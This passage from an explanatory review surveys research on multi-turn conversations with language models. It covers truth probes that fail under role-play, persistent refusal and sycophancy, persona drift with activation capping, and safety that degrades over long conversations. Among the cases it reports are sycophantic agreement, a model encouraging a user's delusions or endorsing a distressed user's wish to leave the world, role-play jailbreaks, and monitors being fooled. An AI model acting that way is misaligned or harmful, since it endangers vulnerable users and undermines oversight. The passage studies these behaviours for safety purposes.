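The third possibility is that the direction never measured facts alone. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) that earlier sentences often affect truth probes even when they are irrelevant to whether a statement is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested published probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. When true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328. In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction that the wrong answer followed. All but one of the published probes scored below chance (0.5), so they were apparently detecting obedience to the instruction more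 than truth.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe, partly on questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored 0.976 on the flat-earther and the other characters. It scored at least 0.900 in all three models they tested, including the Gemma 3 model whose direction reversed in the chakras conversation. This result is puzzling because the training closely resembles the opposite-day remedy. But their tests had only one turn, so the next step would be to run their probe on the chakras conversation.

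Opposite day may also be the wrong training for that conversation. It separates the facts from the answer the assistant has to give, but everyone in the game still knows that the Earth is smaller than the sun. A direction for "what this speaker really thinks" would therefore classify the opposite-day examples correctly. Readings along it would reverse when the assistant endorses chakras, swing back and forth during the argument, and stay the same after a story. If so, the second and third explanations are both partly right, because the model's role changes and the probe partly measures that role.

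One way to test this would be to train a single probe on both general facts and chakra questions, using hidden states from the end of the conversation. Reversing the original direction would correct the probe's answers on chakra questions but make its answers on general facts wrong, so a probe that got new questions of both kinds right would show that the truth could still be read from the hidden states.

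Lampinen and colleagues don't explain the mechanism behind the reversal. They also can't rule out that asking a test question changes the role the model is playing. They tested only a few conversations and concepts.

### If a monitor learns only from first turns

A monitor trained to flag false statements in short exchanges could fail in a conversation like the one about chakras. It would miss the assistant's false claims because they score as true, and it might flag the assistant for correctly telling the user that chakras can't heal bones.

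A similar failure occurs without any obvious role-playing. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect whether a request was still incomplete as a user revealed a task one detail at a time. Probes trained on single questions scored only 0.20 to 0.55 in the middle and later layers of three of the four models. In 74% to 98% of the conversations, these probes classified the request as complete too early, on average by one to two turns.

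Training new probes on the conversations raised the score to about 0.93. Much of that came from later turns being more likely to be complete. When the researchers compared only states from the same turn, the probes averaged about 0.80, and a classifier that used only the user's words scored 0.79. Retraining fixed the reversal, but it gave no evidence that the hidden states provided any information beyond the text.

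*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) trained a separate probe for each turn of a discussion to detect whether a model agreed with the other speaker. The probes' directions became more similar as the discussion went on, which suggests that the first turn is a poor choice for calibration. The paper therefore uses one direction trained on all turns.

Retraining the probe at every turn would also make changes in the model hard to distinguish from changes in the probe. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of a prompt given to the same Llama model. On the rival trials, probes retrained for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes were perfect on the ally trials, but on the rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. A fixed probe can do worse, however, when the model has to infer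 the bit from other information in the prompt. In that case, probes trained on the original game fell as low as 0.282, while retrained ones reached 1.000.

Length causes a separate problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did poorly on long ones. Averaging over thousands of tokens can hide a brief harmful passage. Using only the highest-scoring tokens helped with long prompts, but the researchers say the problem is only partly solved for multi-turn conversations.

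Developers could test the monitor during the conversation with questions whose answers are known, but the questions would have to be about the conversation's topic, which the developer may not know in advance. General facts are the easiest to use, but in the chakras conversation the margin on general facts stayed roughly stable while the margin on the topic reversed. The monitor would have passed a test on general facts and still given a wrong reading of what the assistant was telling the user.

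## Why early turns keep their hold on a conversation

In the chakras conversation, a late correction brought the model's readings only part of the way back, so the earlier turns still had some influence. Early turns can also affect how well a model performs ordinary tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared giving models the same instructions all at once with giving them one piece at a time. Average performance was 39% lower when the pieces arrived separately.

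### The same instruction in pieces

In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will answer three hours. The right answer with melting is five hours, but the wrong answer is already in the transcript when the user mentions the melting.

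The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each of about 600 instructions, which also covered code, database queries, software commands, table captions and summaries. GPT-4o-mini played the user. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came piece by piece. The rewording of the instructions explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their usual performance when they received all the pieces in one list.

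To find out what kind of loss this was, Laban and colleagues calculated two numbers from the ten scores *S* for each instruction:

$$\text{aptitude}=P_{90}(S),\qquad \text{unreliability}=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

Here $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles, which stand for a good run and a bad one. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83 in a good run and 70 in a bad one with complete instructions, but 71 and 20 with split instructions. Across all the models, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

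On a task where each answer is either right or wrong, a model that solves a problem in six of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that never solves it scores 0 on both. The small fall in aptitude therefore means that the models could still solve most of the problems but no longer did so every time.

Making GPT-4o less random didn't make it reliable when instructions were split across turns. At temperature 0, its unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 on split ones. The researchers think small differences in an early reply grow over the following turns.

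The earlier conversation seems to hurt performance even when the user repeats everything at the end. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the instruction came in pieces and 76.6% when a final message restated them all. It scored 90.9% when given the same list in a new conversation. In the 2026 version of their paper, Laban and colleagues explain that the final message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, which may account for some of the difference. They advise users to collect their requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

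### Newer models lose less, mainly on code

Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In their study of accepted and rejected changes, Chen and colleagues also compared complete and split instructions. Average accuracy across eight models fell from 91.7% with complete instructions to 55.4% with split ones. The table shows four of the newer models.

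| Model | Code, complete | Code, split | Database, complete | Database, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.0% | 88.0% | 94.4% | 42.1% |

Three of these models lost at most three percentage points on code, but all four lost more than half their accuracy on database queries. Five of the eight models in the study scored either 42.1% or 43.0% on the split database tasks, although their abilities differ a lot, so something in the tasks or the scoring probably also limits performance there.

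Rewording can also matter more than it did in the original experiment. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used 750 questions to test systems that search documents before answering. For some systems, much of the loss appeared even when all the pieces of a split question arrived in one message.

Real conversations show a similar decline, though its cause is less clear. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The score may have fallen because follow-up questions are harder, a problem that the split instructions avoid.

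Generating text one token at a time doesn't make the loss inevitable. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to an instruction split across turns as they would to the complete one. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. This fits the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that the models can do the tasks but misjudge what the user wants.

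### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Laban and colleagues suspected that models rely too much on their own early answers. Li, Li and colleagues tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) by editing the transcripts of split conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100. One likely reason is that earlier replies contain useful work as well as mistakes.

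They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had clearly worsened the model's result. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies to the same user messages. Most replacements made no difference, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result.

That figure overstates the effect of the replies, because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If every rerun had a 15% chance of doing better by luck, six independent reruns would produce at least one improvement in 62% of conversations. The researchers therefore also reran some of Qwen3-14B's conversations without edits. The edited reruns improved more on average, which is better evidence that particular replies did harm.

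### Does one refusal lead to another?

A reply can also influence later ones by setting an example. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) used a method they call History-Echoes to measure how often a behaviour carries over from one turn to the next. They studied hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal and sycophancy. One sycophancy test checked whether the model agreed with a confident user who was wrong, and another checked whether it failed to confirm a right answer from a user who expressed self-doubt.

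The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters on six datasets, using 100 conversations of 20 turns for each dataset. The questions didn't build on one another, but they placed similar ones next to each other to keep each conversation on one topic. They identified the behaviours by matching answers and key phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a manual check found errors in 6.5% of cases.

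They then treated each conversation as a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The behaviour is either present (+) or absent (−), which gives four transition probabilities:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}P(+\mid +)&P(-\mid +)\\P(+\mid -)&P(-\mid -)\end{pmatrix},\qquad \operatorname{Tr}(T)=P(+\mid +)+P(-\mid -)=1+\lambda_2$$

The trace, Tr(*T*), is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, and the matrix's second eigenvalue is $\lambda_2 = \mathrm{Tr}(T) - 1$. Since $P(-\mid -)=1-P(+\mid -)$, this eigenvalue equals $P(+\mid +)-P(+\mid -)$, which is how much more likely the behaviour is after a turn that had it than after one that didn't. If the previous turn makes no difference, the eigenvalue is 0 and the trace is 1.

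On SORRY-Bench, a set of mostly harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. The trace is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57, and the eigenvalue is 0.57. In a Markov chain, the difference after *n* turns is $\lambda_2^n$, so the example works out as follows:

| Turns later | Chance of refusal if the model refused now | If it answered now | Difference |
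|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 33.0% | 57.0 points |
| 2 | 84.3% | 51.8% | 32.5 points |
| 4 | 79.2% | 68.6% | 10.6 points |
| 5 | 78.1% | 72.1% | 6.0 points |

After five turns, only about 6% of the original dependence is left, and both columns are approaching 77%. An early refusal therefore has a lasting effect mainly by making the next refusal more likely. Its influence probably lasts somewhat longer than the table shows, because Simhi and colleagues also found small separate effects from two and three turns back.

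The average trace over the six datasets was 1.31. Refusal carried over most strongly, followed by sycophancy and then hallucination. But a behavior can repeat often without being a strong habit. On one set of factual questions, 74% of the answers that came after a wrong answer were also wrong, but so were 62% of those that came after a right answer.

### A habit or a run of similar questions?

Grouping similar questions in the same conversation can raise the trace even if the model cannot see the earlier turns. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests about weapons and 30% of requests for gossip, and half of the conversations are about each topic. After a refusal, the topic is three times as likely to be weapons as gossip, so the chance of another refusal is 75%. After an answer, the chance of a refusal is 37.5%. The trace is 0.75 + 0.625 = 1.375, although the model treats every request independently.

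Simhi and colleagues report two results that bear on this problem. For the first, they shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were usually unrelated. For the second, they tested only Llama-3.1-8B and compared its answers to the same question after turns that showed the behaviour and after turns that didn't. The last column is the sum of the two probabilities they report for that test.

| Dataset | Trace, similar neighbours | Trace, shuffled | Trace, same question (Llama only) |
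|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination: TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal: SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal: Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy: user is right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy: user is wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The average fell to 1.06 after shuffling, which the researchers interpret as evidence that habits depend on a coherent topic. But shuffling also separates questions that the model would treat alike, so a model without habits would show the same drop.

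The same-question test is more informative and shows a much smaller effect. The refusal traces drop from almost 1.6 to 1.17 and 1.05, while the sycophancy traces drop less. Much of refusal's apparent persistence may therefore come from runs of similar requests. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the main results average three models and the test used a small, selected set of questions.

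Even this test doesn't isolate the effect of the previous reply, because the question before it could also differ. A stricter experiment would keep the rest of the transcript the same and replace one refusal with an answer, much as Li and colleagues replaced single replies.

### The angle between refusing and answering

Simhi and colleagues also looked for signs of these habits in hidden states, at the first token of each answer. They averaged the hidden states from turns with a behaviour, did the same for turns without it, and measured the angle between the two averages:

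$$\cos\theta=\frac{\bar h_{+}\cdot\bar h_{-}}{\lVert\bar h_{+}\rVert\,\lVert\bar h_{-}\rVert}$$

The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, its rank correlation with the trace was 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The researchers describe a "geometric trap", in which a behaviour is harder for a model to leave when the two states are further apart.

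The shuffled conversations count against this explanation, because the angles hardly changed but the traces fell almost to 1. A wide angle therefore isn't enough to keep a model in a behaviour. The angle may also partly reflect wording, since many refusals begin with the same few words, while right and wrong factual answers can begin with almost anything.

The researchers also measured how far the hidden states turned when a model changed its behaviour. On average, they covered 77% of the angle, which could mean that the new state keeps a trace of the old one. But they covered about 94% on SORRY-Bench, where behaviour was among the most persistent, and only about half on TriviaQA, where it was among the least persistent. If a trap caused the persistence, the states should turn less where behaviour is more persistent. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that these results are mixed and that their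 study doesn't establish what causes the persistence.

### Conversations that end in the same place

In the refusal example, the chance of a refusal approaches 77% no matter how the conversation begins. A state that many starting points lead to is called an attractor. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics. They turned each message into a text embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, which left mostly style and approach.

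When a model debated a copy of itself, the debates started close together and drifted towards a region typical of that model. This also happened when the speakers had neutral roles instead of opposing sides, and repeated runs ended in similar regions. When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

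Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence than these patterns. For each model *A*, it divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of *A*'s own endpoints, $W_A$. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separate regions, but the numerator already includes both spreads:

$$\frac{d^2(A,B)}{W_A}=1+\frac{W_B}{W_A}+\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

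Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres of the two sets of endpoints. The score can't be below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

An attractor is almost the opposite of an early turn with lasting influence. If debates with different openings end in the same region, the model has more influence on the ending than the opening does. The model doesn't have to represent that ending in advance, because each message adds more of the model's usual style to the transcript, which makes the next message more likely to have that style too. These results come from text embeddings, so they don't show whether the hidden states contain information about where the debate will end.

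### A plan that fades after one action

A written plan seems more like an early turn that should guide later ones. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested this on agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. Their agents played ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. Before the second action, the agent received a message requesting a step-by-step plan.

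The researchers then made two versions of each history. Both contained the same actions and observations, but only one contained the request for a plan and the agent's answer. Before each later action, they compared the model's hidden states in the two versions:

$$\text{contrast}=1-\cos(h_{\text{with plan}},\,h_{\text{without plan}})$$

A contrast of 0 means that the two hidden states point in the same direction. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast over 80 tasks fell about fourfold, from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it fell 5.6-fold.

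The contrast between the histories with and without the plan could shrink even if the model hadn't forgotten the plan. Just before the first action, the plan is the latest text in one history and missing from the other. An unrelated exchange in the same place might also have a large effect that soon fades, and Mehta and Datta note that they would need filler text of the same length to rule this out. The agent's first action and its written reasons are also added to both histories, so the one without the plan soon contains some of the plan's content. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time.

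A separate test shows that a small contrast isn't a good reason to delete old messages. Llama-3.1-70B completed 56.7% of its runs with the full history, but only 22.0% when the software kept just the system prompt and the four latest messages. It completed 20.7% when the software also kept the plan. The agent evidently needed other information from the deleted messages, such as what it had already seen and done. The researchers no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they can't say how certain these differences are.

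### Why a lasting habit isn't foresight

A habit can last even as each message loses its influence, because every reply adds another example of it. If a model refuses early on and is still refusing by the sixth turn, deleting the first refusal might change very little.

A plan can be carried forward in the same way. Suppose an agent plans to take an apple from the fridge, heat it and put it on the table. Once the transcript shows that the agent is holding the apple, it may need only the task and the latest observation to work out that it should use the microwave next. Its behaviour still follows the plan, but its hidden states depend less on the message where it wrote the plan.

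Neither process requires the model to represent a later turn. In the SORRY-Bench example, knowing whether the model refuses now changes the estimated chance of a refusal two turns later by 32.5 percentage points, so a probe that detected only the current refusal could also predict later ones.

To test for anticipation, researchers could compare pairs of conversations in which the model has refused at the same points so far. Both conversations would then continue with the same requests, but the model would refuse them in only one. A predictor that used only the pattern of past refusals would make the same forecast for both. If a probe could tell the conversations apart before those requests arrived, and a good text predictor couldn't, the hidden states would contain information about the model's later behaviour that its visible habits don't explain.

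## Keeping the assistant's character steady in long sessions

A chatbot's whole manner can change during a conversation, not only a single behaviour such as refusing. In one simulated exchange about AI consciousness, Qwen3-32B began with cautious answers. Later, as the user kept mentioning that their family was worried, the model told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use the term persona drift for when a model moves away from the helpful, professional character its developers trained it to play. They tried to detect and prevent this drift in hidden states.

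### A direction for the usual assistant

The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, from consultants and editors to ghosts and sea monsters. For each character, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, including one asking for an opinion of people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether each of the 1,200 replies played the character fully, partly or not at all. They then averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the full role-play replies to get one vector, and did the same for the partial ones. They also averaged the hidden states from replies in which the model answered as itself.

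They then looked for the directions along which the character vectors differed most. In all three models, the direction with the most variation ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluators and consultants. The usual assistant was almost at the evaluator end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the others they checked.

The Assistant Axis itself is a simple difference of averages:

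$$a=\bar h_{\text{usual}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{usual}}$ is the average hidden state when the model answers as itself, and $\bar h_r$ is the vector for one of the *R* fully played characters. The projection of a hidden state onto this axis measures how far that state lies towards the assistant's end. A low projection indicates that the model is unlike its usual self, but doesn't identify the character it has taken on.

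Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. The researchers asked Qwen its name while it was playing a debugger. Without steering, it identified itself as Qwen, but when they pushed it away from the assistant's end of the axis, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

### Which conversations move the model

To see how the projection changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in chats of up to 15 turns, with 100 chats on each of four subjects. The projection stayed close to its usual range in coding chats and mostly did in writing chats. It fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models tested, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

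Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the projection high. It fell when users pressed the model about its inner experience, shared their distress or asked for a particular literary voice.

The researchers then used a text embedding of each user message to predict the projection of the next reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection, but only 10% of the variation in how much the projection changed from the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where it was before.

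If every message pushed the model a certain distance and the pushes added up, the message should have predicted the change better than the position. A model whose position is set afresh each turn can produce both figures. Suppose the position depends only on the latest message plus random noise, and the message explains a share *R²* of its variation. If the message-driven parts of two consecutive positions have correlation ρ, then

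$$R^2_{\text{change}}=\frac{R^2(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-\rho R^2)}$$

With *R²* at 0.65 and ρ at 0.55, this gives 0.10. A correlation of 0.55 is plausible because people usually stay on one subject for several messages.

Drift could still build up through the conversation itself. One user complained that the model was "still hedging", which only makes sense after earlier replies, so the latest message can reflect part of the history. The predictions also covered all four subjects together, so some of their success may come from distinguishing coding from therapy. A cleaner experiment would put the same final message after different histories.

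One case study suggests that recovery can take several turns. A user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the projection dropped. It rose again as the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Once the projection was back in its usual range, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

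In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer sessions, using 57 records of real work with coding agents. At various points they copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language is, and then discarded the copy. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer matched the assistant's usual manner, which for this question means saying that it has no preferences. The drift gap is how much lower the score was after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

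With Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and shrank slightly afterwards. In one session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no shift after five steps but a clear one by step 25. Text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real history. The shift therefore seems to come from the kind of material in the context, and it doesn't keep growing.

The gap may also be very small. Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.165 points with the main judge but only 0.037 when the researchers combined five judges. Among newer models, the gap ranged from 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 to 0.01 for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.16.

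These results are consistent with the finding that coding keeps models close to the usual assistant. A model can remain a competent programmer, with a high projection, and still say it likes Python.

### How activation capping works

Constantly steering a model towards the assistant's end could reduce its abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes a hidden state only if its projection falls below a threshold τ:

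$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection of the hidden state *h* onto it. The software subtracts τ from the projection. If the result is positive, the minimum is 0 and the hidden state stays as it is. If the result is negative, the software adds just enough of *v* to raise the projection to τ.

For example, suppose hidden states have only two numbers, *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 1.5. The state (2, −1) has a projection of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is 1.1 below τ, so the software adds 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8). The table compares this with ordinary steering, which adds the same amount to every state.

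| Original state | Projection | After capping | Projection | After ordinary steering | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.4 | (2.66, −0.12) | 1.5 | (2.66, −0.12) | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | 2.0 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (2.66, 1.88) | 3.1 |

Capping leaves everything at right angles to the axis unchanged. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses clearer terms, calling this operation a floor and reserving "cap" for a maximum.

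The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 replies, which included ordinary answers and role-play. They say this value is close to the assistant's average, so capping probably adjusts many ordinary replies slightly. Capping worked only when they applied it to several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama). They didn't test it in Gemma.

### Fewer harmful replies, with no measured loss of ability

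The main test used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character and then ask it for something harmful. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% according to the paper, or "roughly 50%" according to Anthropic's summary. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so even a 60% reduction would leave more than a quarter of them working. Capping didn't reduce overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

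The researchers apparently chose the best layers and threshold using these same tests, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse. Each prompt also contains only one request. The evidence about long sessions comes from a few conversations that the researchers replayed with capping, keeping the user messages the same.

In one of these, the uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. In the conversation about AI consciousness, the capped Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions. These are large improvements on serious failures, but there are too few examples to estimate how often capping would help. A fixed threshold also relies on the axis keeping its meaning throughout a session, and the meaning of the truth direction changed during the chakras conversation.

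### Later tests of the axis

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the derivation in Qwen3-32B with only 30 characters and 50 questions. Their English axis was almost identical to the published one, with a cosine similarity of 0.964 (1 means the same direction). Steering the model towards the assistant's end of the axis also worked again, reducing harmful help across nine languages from 51% to 23% on prompts that tell it to play an unscrupulous character.

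The English threshold didn't carry over to other languages. Yoo and colleagues derived separate axes for 30 more languages, and their similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30, the model's ordinary state was below the English threshold. Capping with the English settings would therefore alter replies to a Swahili speaker even if the model hadn't drifted.

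Ding and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B along the published axis after a long coding session. As they increased the steering strength, the projection recovered but the judged score fell by 0.24 points, which shows that restoring the projection needn't restore the behaviour. They steered at a single middle layer and didn't check whether the text remained fluent, so this isn't a failed replication of capping.

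Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had Llama-3.1-8B speak as a terse nurse while they replaced some of its stored keys and values with those of an anxious student. Replacing them in either the early or the middle layers made the stored values there resemble the student's about equally. But only the middle-layer replacement made the model use the student's typical phrases, about 15 times per 100 words. They tested one pair of characters, with ten short replies per condition.

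Developers can also restore the assistant's manner without access to hidden states. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI without preferences and showed it how to format a command. This raised the scores of nearly all 23 models they tested to almost the maximum. However, the reminder practically gives the model the answer to a question about its favourite language, so the improvement is less impressive than it sounds.

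### Persona vectors track particular traits

The Assistant Axis grew out of persona vectors, which researchers introduced in 2025 to monitor and steer particular traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe the method. A model answers questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to avoid it, and the persona vector is the difference between the average hidden states:

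$$v_{\text{trait}}=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

A developer can track a reply's projection onto this vector or add the vector to change the trait. When a user is distressed, a sycophancy vector could be more informative than the Assistant Axis, because comforting the user and agreeing with their delusions might both sound unlike the usual assistant, but only agreeing with the delusions is sycophantic.

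Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Traits useful for carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were already strong, and adding steering vectors hardly increased them, partly because a trait that scores above 70 out of 100 has little room to rise. The largest gains were in traits the models normally show little of, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. Watching for unwanted traits and subtracting their vectors may therefore be a more useful way to keep an assistant steady than strengthening wanted traits, but Zeng and colleagues tested only adding vectors.

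The method also needs examples of the trait. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-20b to play an evil character, it refused, so they had no replies to calculate the vector from and had to take one from a fine-tuned copy of the model. A developer could have the same problem with any trait that a model has learned to refuse to portray.

### A familiar manner can accompany bad advice

A model's distance from its usual assistant character is only moderately related to how often it gives harmful replies. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a character in one turn and then asked it a harmful question in the next. The further the model was from the assistant in the first turn, as measured by a lower projection, the more often it gave a harmful reply, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful replies. Reading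 the word "angel" or "demon" in the prompt would have been enough to predict that difference, without using hidden states.

A model can also sound like the usual assistant and still give harmful advice. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen was playing a trafficker, and the user asked how it chose its victims. Steering it towards the assistant removed the menace and made it answer like a recruitment consultant, but it still mentioned identifying vulnerable people. The example used ordinary steering, and capping might have done better. A safety test therefore has to check what the advice would help someone do, as well as its tone.

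Desirable traits don't guarantee good judgement either. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1 towards a conscientious and agreeable character and found that 60.0% of harmful requests succeeded. The figure was 28.8% for a neutral character and 25.6% for one that combined narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. An agreeable model may be more willing to do what it's told. But a second model, QwQ-32B, showed no such clear pattern.

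### When the user wants someone else

Some users have good reasons to want a character other than the usual assistant. A novelist may need a bitter narrator, and a language student may want to practise with an impatient waiter. For them, drift can mean a return to the usual assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models gradually lose an assigned character and fall back on their default style. Capping could make this worse, because it also pushes the model toward the usual assistant.

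The paper on the Assistant Axis gives only limited evidence about whether capping makes a model worse at fiction and role-play. With capping, Qwen still agreed to play a broker of inside information but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives, which is what a developer would want. However, none of the paper's four ability tests measured fiction or role-play, and requests for a particular literary voice were among those that lowered the projection onto the axis. A useful test would ask capped and uncapped models to write the same harmless villain, then ask readers which version they found more convincing.

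Developers can also stabilise the character that the user chose. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a system that predicts before each reply how strongly to express each of five broad personality traits, given the conversation and the chosen character. It then steers the model to match. An impatient waiter could stay impatient but become kinder when the student is upset. The system would still need a separate check on what the waiter says, because the five traits don't distinguish safe advice from dangerous advice.

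## Detecting a harmful course before the next reply

A filter that checks each message on its own must treat the same message the same way in every conversation. Suppose a user says they want to hurt a former colleague and, twenty messages later, asks where people at the colleague's company usually park. A new employee might ask the same question. The filter can only allow both or block both, because it doesn't use the earlier message.

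In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) gave chat models harmful goals, either in a single request or through a simulated user who pursued the goal in about four steps. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help in response to 9.9% of the single requests and in 86.4% of the longer conversations. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0% and 14.4%. Four independent chances of 9.9% would produce harmful help in only about 34% of conversations, so having more chances to fail does not fully explain Llama's increase.

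### What developers changed

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training could degrade. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

The following month, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations.

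OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the next change, which added safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. Like the belief state in an old booking system, a summary puts the relevant history in a form that people can check. But the chatbot still has to act on it, which the models in the booking experiments didn't always do.

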